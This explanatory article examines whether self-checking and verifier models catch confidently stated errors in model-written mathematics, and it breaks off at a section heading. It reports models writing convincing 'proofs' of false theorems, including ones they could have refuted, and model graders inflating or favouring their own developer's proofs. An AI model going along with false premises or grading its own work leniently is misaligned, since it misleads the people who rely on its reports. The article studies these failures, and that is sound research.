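# Do self-checking and debate between language models catch confident mistakes in mathematics?

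## Why a fluent solution can be wrong

Self-checking and debate both use language models to find mistakes in mathematics written by language models. In self-checking, a model reviews its own solution. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same problem, read one another's answers and revise. People use these methods because models now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. But the checker is the same sort of program as the writer and may well make mistakes in the same places. This matters most for mistakes stated with no sign of doubt.

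### How a model writes a solution

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a solution, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until a token that marks the end comes up. For a question $q$, the probability of a whole solution $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

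$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

No factor in that product tests whether a statement is true. Developers shape the probabilities by first training the network to predict text that people wrote, from which it learns what mathematical prose looks like. Later they usually reward it for right answers, among other things, which makes true statements more likely, but nothing checks each sentence after it is written. Suppose that after "17 × 24 =" the network gives 408 a probability of 0.97 and 418 a probability of 0.02. It will occasionally write 418 and begin the next sentence with "Hence", just as it would after 408. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, often rechecks its arithmetic, but it does so by sampling more text.

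Small error rates add up over a long argument. If each of 40 steps is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole argument is right with probability $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. About a third of such arguments would then contain at least one wrong step, written as fluently as the rest. Real steps are not independent, so this figure is only a guide.

### Final answers and proofs

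A program can grade some problems by comparing the final answer with a key. On the AIME, an American high-school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Other problems ask for a proof, and somebody has to read every step to grade it. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through the AIME, asks for proofs.

The two can come apart. In Problem 5 of USAMO 2025, one raises each entry in row $n$ of Pascal's triangle to the power $k$ and takes the average:

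$$A_k(n)=\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}.$$

The task is to find, with proof, every whole number $k \ge 1$ for which this average is a whole number in every row $n \ge 1$. Setting $n=2$ gives $(2+2^k)/3$, which is an integer only when $k$ is even. A solver might then try $k=2$ and $k=4$ for a few values of $n$, see integers each time, and answer "all even $k$". That answer is correct, but the solver hasn't proved that every even $k$ works, which is the hard part. Grading against an answer key would give this solution full marks, and a correct final answer can also sway a human or machine grader.

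Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof or Bluff?* that models often extended a pattern from small cases to all cases without proof. The researchers also saw signs of training on final answers. On the same Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then put only the number 2 in a box as its answer, because its training had rewarded boxed answers.

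### Three kinds of confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model presents as certain. The certainty can show in three ways, and a method that deals with one may do nothing about another.

A confident mistake is easiest to recognize when the model states its confidence. Suppose someone asks a model how many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and how confident it is in its answer as a percentage. The model subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 from 1,000 and replies "300, 98% confident". The correct count is 400, because the model subtracted the 100 multiples of 10 twice.

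Agreement across repeated attempts can indicate a model's confidence without the model having to state a percentage, but a model can agree with itself and be wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three. If the host has instead forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins half the time. A model might answer this second version twenty times and give "two thirds" in nineteen of them, because the famous version appears so often in its training text. Further attempts would be unlikely to correct the mistake.

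A proof can also sound certain throughout and still be wrong. The claim "Since the gaps between consecutive terms tend to zero, the sequence is Cauchy, and hence it converges" is false, though it reads like a line from a textbook. The sequence $\sqrt{1}, \sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}, \dots$ has gaps that shrink to zero, but it grows without limit. The mistake is in calling the sequence Cauchy, and a reader who accepts that word without checking it will miss the error.

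### Calibration

Calibration is the usual test of stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 problems at 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then answers 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The 60% answers are exactly calibrated, and the 90% answers are overconfident by 18 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level, which here is $(100 \times 18 + 50 \times 0)/150 = 12$ points.

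Good calibration alone does not expose mistakes. A model that solves 80% of problems and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify the wrong answers. Even when 98% confidence is well calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 answers given at that level are wrong, and finding them requires a check that can distinguish right from wrong answers within that group.

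### Olympiad proofs, in 2025 and now

*Proof or Bluff?* measured the gap between how finished a proof looks and how good it is. Petrov and colleagues began testing reasoning models within hours of the release of the USAMO 2025 problems. They eventually tested eleven, with four attempts at each of the six problems. Four judges, all with experience at or near national-team level for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), graded the proofs, with two judges per problem and seven points for a full solution. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored 2.0 or less. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always wrote as if they had. The notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had not solved the problem.

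The researchers then asked three of the models to grade the proofs, and gave them the marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample grading to work from. Here is what each gave its own work, out of 42:

| Model | Human judges | The model's grade for its own proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 |

The o3-mini grader was lenient with nearly every model, so this is not good evidence of favouritism. It gave 23.8 points to QwQ, whose proofs had earned 1.2 from the judges, and only 18.4 to the best model in the study. Its grades were almost no help in telling which proofs were right. The o4-mini grader was much more accurate on weak proofs from other developers' models (it gave 2.0 points to Claude 3.7, compared with 1.5 from the judges), but it tended to favour proofs from OpenAI models, including its own.

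Those scores are now history. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group that runs the evaluation platform MathArena, put GPT-5.5 at 98.2% on USAMO 2026 and GPT-5.4 at 95.2%. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote made the first perfect AI score at the IMO, as Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported; Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of 42 points a year earlier. Self-grading has improved as well, unevenly. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 gave its own proofs 95.8% where the final human-reviewed grade was 95.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 58.9% against 47.0%. (The human reviewers started from machine grades, which may have pulled the two closer together.)

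Research problems are even harder. First Proof tests models on unpublished questions that mathematicians supply from their own work. In its second round, the best model got six or seven of ten right, allowing for minor flaws that are easy to fix, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined wrong proofs of questions from the first round. One question was whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, and they are not. Gemini 2.5 Flash began its proof by declaring one of them equivalent to a simpler measure, which is false in three dimensions, and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The rest of the proof followed correctly from that claim. All eight proofs in the study relied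 on at least one unsupported claim of this sort. Eight proofs by a small, older model are weak evidence of how often this happens today, but they show how a proof written without reservation can contain a false step where a reader expects background knowledge.

### Proofs of false theorems

When a model goes along with a request to prove a false theorem, its conclusion is wrong as well as its proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested how models handle such requests in *BrokenMath*. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini, which was given the solution, turn each into a plausible but demonstrably false statement. For example, Problem 2 of USAMO 2025 asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. An IMO medallist reworded the altered statements and discarded the weak ones,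 leaving 504. Ten models then received the false statements. Three GPT-5-mini calls voted on whether each reply had noticed that the statement was false or had gone along with it, and the resulting labels matched human labels 95% of the time.

GPT-5, the best of the ten models, "proved" 29.0% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. Models did worse when they could not solve the original problem. On proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions when it could not solve the original and 21.5% when it could. The 21.5% is perhaps stranger, since in those cases the model could prove the true statement and still wrote a proof of one that contradicts it.

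Part of this is compliance, since a request to prove something presupposes that it is true. When the researchers told models to check the statement before starting, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points, so the model had been able to find many of the flaws but had not checked for them. Deference to the user does not fully explain the problem, though. In another experiment, the researchers planted the false theorem in the conversation as if the model had come up with it, and the rates rose by as much as 15.6 points. The set-up is artificial, but the result is a concern for anyone who wants a model to check its own work.

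Selecting replies by the models' stated confidence helped little. Petrov and colleagues drew 16 replies to each problem from two Qwen models and kept either the most confident reply or the least confident one. The only sizeable improvement, 6.4 points, came from keeping the larger model's least confident reply.

Newer models do better, but their results don't closely follow their olympiad scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a research-level successor, BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on the abstracts of recent papers. GPT-5.5 avoided offering a proof in 71.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had a nearly perfect score on USAMO 2026, but it claimed to prove most of these false statements. These figures date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

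It may help to let models say that they have not solved a problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models, up to GPT-6 Astra Pro, 200 open conjectures and allowed "unresolved" as an answer. After three passes, 75 conjectures were still unresolved, and the models had offered a proof or counterexample for the other 125. A fresh instance of the same model approved 84% of those 125 answers. No expert has checked them for the study, so the number of confident errors among them is unknown.

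### Whether the written reasoning helps a reader

One might hope that a reader could catch the mistakes, given that models show their working. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured this under the name error verifiability: how well a written justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. A rater first judges the bare answer. That splits the answers into four groups: wrong ones the rater missed, wrong ones the rater caught, right ones the rater doubted and right ones the rater accepted. A rater then judges with the justification in view, and the score averages the accuracy $v$ in the four groups:

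$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, missed}}+v_{\text{wrong, caught}}+v_{\text{right, doubted}}+v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right).$$

Averaging across the four groups prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a rater is also right 90% of the time, but gets 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the four groups, which averages to 0.5, no better than chance.

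In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four of the 152 judgments in each condition, so it is not good evidence that justifications hurt, but the justifications did not visibly help these students.

For the larger comparison, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters. They took wrong answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that the raters had caught when shown only the answer, and measured how many the raters still caught after reading the reasoning. The raters still caught 77% for Tulu 3.1, a small model with 88% accuracy, but 26% for DeepSeek-V3, which had 96% accuracy. Some of the drop in detection after reading the reasoning may come from the set-up, because the raters had room to think when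 they saw only the answer but had to reply at once when they saw the reasoning. A model that is nearly always right also leaves few errors to study, and those are probably on the trickier questions. The pattern is not uniform. On the harder MATH500 set, Llama 4 Maverick was 90% accurate and had the best verifiability of the seven models, 0.833, while Qwen3 was 98% accurate and scored 0.516, close to chance. More accurate models often, but not always, seem to make errors that are harder to spot.

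Training that rewards preferred answers may be one cause. After this training, Tulu 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82%. But among wrong answers that raters had missed at first, the share they caught after reading the reasoning fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect that the training made every justification more polished, including those for wrong answers, though the remaining errors may also just be subtler.

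One attempt to put doubt back into the text rewrote a model's least confident justifications to sound unsure. Hedging all the justifications usually worked about as well, because none of three confidence measures singled out the errors. New information did help in mathematics. When a model compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, verifiability rose in every case tested, by 0.024 to 0.083.

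## How the accuracy of a checker is measured

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer or proof is correct. To measure its accuracy, researchers run it on answers whose correctness they already know and count four outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes it | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Verifier flags it | false rejection | catch |

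The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags. If it flags 70 of 100 wrong answers, its catch rate is 70% and the other 30 are false acceptances. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Precision is the share of the answers it passes that are right. Plain accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are correct.

Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, uses it for a wrong proof that a grader passes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, use it for a right answer that a model flags. "Recall" also has different meanings. Grayzel's recall of 0.912 is the share of good proofs that a majority vote passed, while the recall of 68.3% in Samanta, Magesh and colleagues is a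 catch rate. Several benchmarks report the catch rate as the "true negative rate".

### Why the share of wrong answers matters

Suppose a checker catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. If it reads 1,000 answers from a writer who is usually right and 1,000 from a writer who is usually wrong, a larger share of the answers it passes will be correct for the first writer than for the second.

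| | 20% of answers wrong | 80% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 560 |
| Wrong answers passed | 60 | 240 |
| Right answers passed | 760 | 190 |
| Right answers flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 7% | 56% |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 75% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but in the second one more than half of what it approves is wrong. In general, if $b$ is the base rate (the share of answers that are wrong before any checking), $c$ the catch rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, then

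$$\text{share of passed answers that are wrong}=\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c)+(1-b)(1-r)}.$$

The checker would need a catch rate of 98.75% to bring that share down to 5% in the second column, assuming it still passed 95% of right answers. People most want a checker for hard problems, where writers are wrong more often, so a precision figure from easy problems will usually be too high for them.

### Plain accuracy and kappa

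IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 candidate proofs of olympiad problems, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. Grayzel sampled 200 of them and counted a 6 or 7 as a pass. A grader that fails every proof without reading it agrees with the experts on 71.5% of that sample, and on 65.9% of the full set, because most of the proofs are bad. It also has a perfect catch rate. The weakest model in Grayzel's comparison agreed with the experts 79.5% of the time, only eight points better than failing every proof.

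Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Suppose experts pass 30 of 100 proofs and a model passes 40. They both pass 25 and both fail 55, so $p_o = 0.80$. By chance they would both pass $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ and both fail $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$, so $p_e = 0.54$. Kappa is then $(0.80-0.54)/(1-0.54) \approx 0.57$. For the grader that fails everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.715, so kappa is zero.

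Kappa still depends on the base rate. The checker in the table above has a kappa of 0.68 in the first column and 0.45 in the second. Comparing kappas from different benchmarks can therefore mislead, even when both numbers are correct.

Grades from 0 to 7 need a measure that treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a seven-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this, as in Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*:

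$$\kappa_{\text{quad}}=1-\frac{\sum_{g=0}^{7}\sum_{h=0}^{7}(g-h)^2\,O_{gh}}{\sum_{g=0}^{7}\sum_{h=0}^{7}(g-h)^2\,E_{gh}}.$$

$O_{gh}$ is the number of proofs that got grade $g$ from one grader and $h$ from the other, and $E_{gh}$ is the number expected by chance. Because the difference between the grades is squared, a disagreement between 0 and 7 counts 49 times as much as one between 5 and 6. That suits exam marking, but it can understate the errors that matter here, since raising a 5 to a 6 turns a fail into a pass under Grayzel's rule.

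### Strictness

How strict a verifier is depends partly on how someone sets it. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models check each of their own answers to mathematics, science and commonsense questions nine times, and tried three rules for combining the checks.

| Flag the answer if | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| any of the nine checks objects | 94.6% | 69.1% |
| most of them object | 70.2% | 30.1% |
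| all nine object | 34.7% | 5.4% |

Neither a checker's catch rate nor the share of right answers it flags means much without the other. For example, the rule with a catch rate of 94.6% also flagged more than two thirds of the right answers.

A fairer comparison holds the false rejection rate fixed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets a cap on false rejections, tries every threshold, and reports the highest catch rate among the thresholds that stay under the cap. It picks the threshold using the test data, so its catch rates are somewhat optimistic.

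Many benchmarks report a single score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate $c$ and the share of right answers passed, $a$. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, $2ca/(c+a)$, which is low whenever either one is low. A checker that passes everything gets 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on balanced F1. Neither score depends on the base rate, but both weight false rejections and false acceptances equally, although a false acceptance is probably worse for someone about to build on a proof.

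### Where the true labels come from

For problems with a final answer, the label usually comes from an answer key, which is easy to apply but doesn't check the reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions whose final answers were right. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the figures may be lower today. A verifier that flags one of these flawed solutions is correct, but scoring against the answer key counts the flag as a false rejection.

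The programs that compare answers with the key also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for one such program on the MATH-500 set. Another program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. According to the review, wrong answers in the key itself affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of human judgments on individual steps.

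Proofs need expert readers, who are expensive and don't always agree. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training and, if they disagreed, added up to two more until three agreed. They threw out about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Experts disagreed most about wrong solutions to hard problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct ones and only 48% of the wrong ones. The benchmark has therefore probably lost some of its subtlest errors, which would inflate catch rates. Experts can also miss an error that a verifier finds, in which case the benchmark counts the catch as a false rejection.

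Researchers can avoid some of this by inserting errors on purpose. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to USAMO 2025 and added errors that should lose a known number of points. The two experts who graded the 48 resulting proofs still gave the same grade only 58% of the time, but their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

Inserted errors may be unlike the ones that models make on their own. When Ospanov and colleagues had a language model insert the errors instead of a person, the models under test graded the results somewhat more accurately (quadratic weighted kappa was 0.07 higher), so the machine-made errors seem to have been easier to grade. Inserted errors are a more serious problem for the study of confident errors, because the model under test never made the mistake and may not be inclined to believe it. To compare models' own mistakes with inserted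 ones, an experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave models their own answers to trivia questions alongside planted wrong answers of three difficulties, and recorded the confidence they stated for each.

The choice of label can greatly change a checker's score. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which language models check a solution step by step and either certify it or decline. Of the certified solutions, 87.6% matched the answer key, but outside language models accepted only 61.0% to 67.6%. Both results could be right, because a solution can reach the correct answer through a bad step. The study had no human grades or formal proofs to settle the difference.

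### Finding the first wrong step

A verifier can flag a wrong solution by luck, or for a bad reason. ProcessBench makes this harder by requiring the verifier to identify the earliest wrong step, or to state that there is none. In one of its 3,400 solutions, the problem is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$, which is 152. The solution correctly reduces the right-hand side to $\cos 208^\circ$, but then uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, which is missing a minus sign, to get $\cos 28^\circ$. A verifier has to identify the step with the false identity. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because later steps can follow correctly from a false one, and people disagree about whether to call those steps wrong.

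The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier gets credit for a solution with an error only if it identifies the step containing the error, so the test is stricter than measuring how often it notices that a solution is wrong. In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

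By the following autumn, ProcessBench had become too easy to show how well verifiers would do on the best models' work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or rested on an earlier mistake. At finding the first error, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to grade individual steps scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B's score dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

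Weak verifiers failed by passing nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and a balanced F1 of 24.7 when judging single steps, which works out to passing about 98% of the correct steps and catching about 14% of the wrong ones.

A checker's score depends on what it is asked to do, even on the same solutions. GPT-5's balanced F1 was 89.5 for judging whole solutions, 85.8 for judging each step and 69.7 for naming the first error. Judging whole solutions is easier partly because a checker gets credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if the step it flags is correct. The score also depends on the prompt. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every step, and then taking the first one it flagged, raised its first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8, but the same change lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*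 (2026), a prompt that told verifiers to be "as critical as possible" helped every model on ProcessBench but did not help a small Qwen reasoning model on Hard2Verify.

A catch rate also depends on which model wrote the solutions, so a rate measured on one model's solutions may not hold for another's. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, and all the verifiers in that comparison caught the largest share in Claude Sonnet 4's.

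The top scores on Hard2Verify show little sign of progress since then. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the step-by-step test with GPT-5.4 in *Reasoning Jury* and got 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 the year before. The test has only 200 solutions, so the margin of error is about three points, which could hide a small gain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 with the team's own prompt. When it flagged a step as wrong, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

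Checkers score lower on more advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called VerifierBench from 888 model-written proofs, at levels from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. They objected to labelling only the first error, because a model's first error is often trivial and the one that invalidates the proof comes later. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated errors that invalidate it from those that a small correction would fix. Another language model then compared each checker's reasons with the experts' analysis. This grading model agreed with human judges 96.7% of the time.

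| Verifier (July 2026) | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs caught | Caught with the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's catches no longer count when its reasons must also be right. If half the proofs in a batch were wrong and the low catch rates in the last two rows held, 39% of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 passed would be wrong, against 25% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 would also reject about a fifth of the good proofs, usually over omissions or notation that the experts considered harmless.

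### Errors the model was sure of

All these catch rates average over errors of very different kinds. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 of them hesitant and 20 confident, and a verifier catches 68 of the hesitant ones and 2 of the confident ones. Its overall catch rate is 70%, but its catch rate on confident errors is 10%. To know whether checking helps with confident mistakes, one needs that second figure:

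$$c_{\text{sure}}=\frac{\text{confident wrong answers that the verifier flags}}{\text{all confident wrong answers}}.$$

The share of confident mistakes a checker catches should be reported with the share of equally confident right answers it wrongly rejects. Otherwise, a checker could score well by flagging every answer that sounds sure.

The ordinary catch rate is a fair substitute for the catch rate on confident mistakes when "confident" means that a proof is written without reservation, because models rarely admit in a proof that they have failed. It is not a fair substitute for the other two senses of confidence, where the model states a high percentage or gives the same wrong answer on every attempt.

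In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring the last of these, though on trivia and science questions. They took a model's main answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the main answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested several error detectors on these errors and on inconsistent ones. Their score was the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. When Qwen2.5-14B judged whether its own answers to science questions were true, it scored 0.67 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 on self-consistent ones.

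With Llama 3.1 8B, the score of a detector that looks for disagreement between samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, because self-consistent errors by definition show no such disagreement. The best detectors were small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, but their score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79 for the same Llama model. Adding a classifier that used a second model's activity raised the 0.79 to 0.87. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. The models were small by today's standards and the numbers may not carry over to mathematics, but the same design would work for any problem with a final answer.

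Mathematical benchmarks very rarely separate errors by how sure the writer was, and ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and VerifierBench do not. Kong and colleagues may even have removed some of the most convincing errors when they chose their proofs. They ran one model several times over each candidate proof, kept proofs on which its verdicts varied, and dropped problems whose proofs it consistently judged correct, because they assumed those problems were easy. This could also have removed wrong proofs that the model accepted every time.

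## Asking a model to review its finished answer

The simplest way to check a model's answer is to have the model review it and change it if it finds a fault. The usual procedure takes three prompts. The model first answers the question, then writes a critique of its answer, then answers the question again with the critique in view. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if nothing outside the model, such as an answer key, a calculator or a person, indicates whether the first answer was right. Some versions skip the written critique.

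Reviewing an answer can fix a mistake or introduce one. In the earlier problem of counting the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a model that had answered 300 might notice its double subtraction and change its answer to 400, but it might also wrongly suspect a mistake in an answer of 400 and change it to 300.

### When a second look helps

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy before the review. Suppose the review breaks a share $b$ of the right answers and repairs a share $c$ of the wrong ones. The right answers afterwards are the ones that survived plus the ones that the review repaired:

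$$a_{\text{new}}=a(1-b)+(1-a)c.$$

Accuracy therefore rises only if $(1-a)c$ is larger than $ab$, or in other words if $c > ab/(1-a)$.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its review changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the review makes 19 of the 950 right ones wrong, so it has to correct 19 of the 50 wrong ones, or 38%, to break even. If the model were right 60% of the time, the review would make 12 of the 600 right answers wrong and would need to correct only 12 of the 400 wrong ones, or 3%. A review that corrects and introduces errors at the same rates for both models can therefore raise the weaker model's accuracy and lower the stronger one's.

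Like the catch rate, $c$ averages over hesitant and confident errors. If all 19 errors repaired in the 95% case were hesitant ones, the review would break even without correcting a single confident error.

If $b$ and $c$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at the point where breakages and repairs cancel out, which is where $ab=(1-a)c$. Solving for $a$ gives $c/(b+c)$. The distance from that limit shrinks by a factor of $1-b-c$ in each round, so after $t$ rounds

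$$a_t=\frac{c}{b+c}+(1-b-c)^t\left(a_0-\frac{c}{b+c}\right).$$

With $b=2\%$ and $c=20\%$ the limit is 91%. A model that starts at 95% sinks towards it, and one that starts at 60% climbs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula and compared its predictions with five rounds of real self-correction. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted accuracy curves closely followed the measured ones. When they artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always ended up at about the same value. But the rates are averages over questions, and if a model never repairs its wrong answer to a particular question, more rounds of the same review won't help with that question.

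### GPT-4 in 2023 and the answer key

The best-known experiment on this is now dated, but it changed how researchers test self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 all 1,319 test problems from the grade-school math set GSM8K, and gave GPT-4 a random 200 of them. Each model then critiqued and revised its answers for up to two rounds. In a separate run, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process once the answer was right.

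| | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |

After GPT-4 reviewed its answers, its number of right answers fell from 191 to 178, so it changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

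Accuracy rose only when the answer key was used to stop the process at every right answer. The models then revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. With $b$ at zero, the limit $c/(b+c)$ is 100%, however small $c$ is. The gains reported for two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, on reasoning problems also relied on an answer key. Those gains did not show that models could correct themselves, because the models did not have to decide whether to change an answer, which is the hardest decision.

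Some of those gains needed hardly any reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds with the answer key. Picking a new option at random after each wrong answer would have raised it to 87.9%. Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues survey this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and call using the answer key this way unrealistic, since anyone who has the right answer doesn't need the model. They also object to experiments that start from a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues had found a clear example of this problem in a writing task with set requirements. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but with fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered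 that to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work in general tasks. They found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for the purpose, and in a few tasks that particularly suit it.

### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*, Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can fix them. According to Samanta and colleagues, the models were poor at finding their errors but could correct them once shown where they were. Samanta and colleagues don't find the second result surprising, because continuing from the last correct step takes the same skill as writing the original solution. If that is right, finding a confident error is harder than fixing it.

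However, a later paper, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), tested three models on a harder version of GSM8K and found that hints about an error's location made all three worse at correcting it. One possible reason is that a model given a hint may still have the faulty reasoning in its context, while a model that restarts from before the error does not.

Li also reports that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, repaired 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7%. Li attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. That would fit the idea that good models' remaining errors are hard to spot, but the evidence is thin. With 500 problems per model, DeepSeek made about 30 errors and repaired about five, so three more repairs would have closed the gap. The formula gives a firmer reason to worry about the stronger model. At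 these repair rates, GPT-3.5 could break nearly 14% of its right answers before its accuracy fell, but DeepSeek could break only about 1%.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

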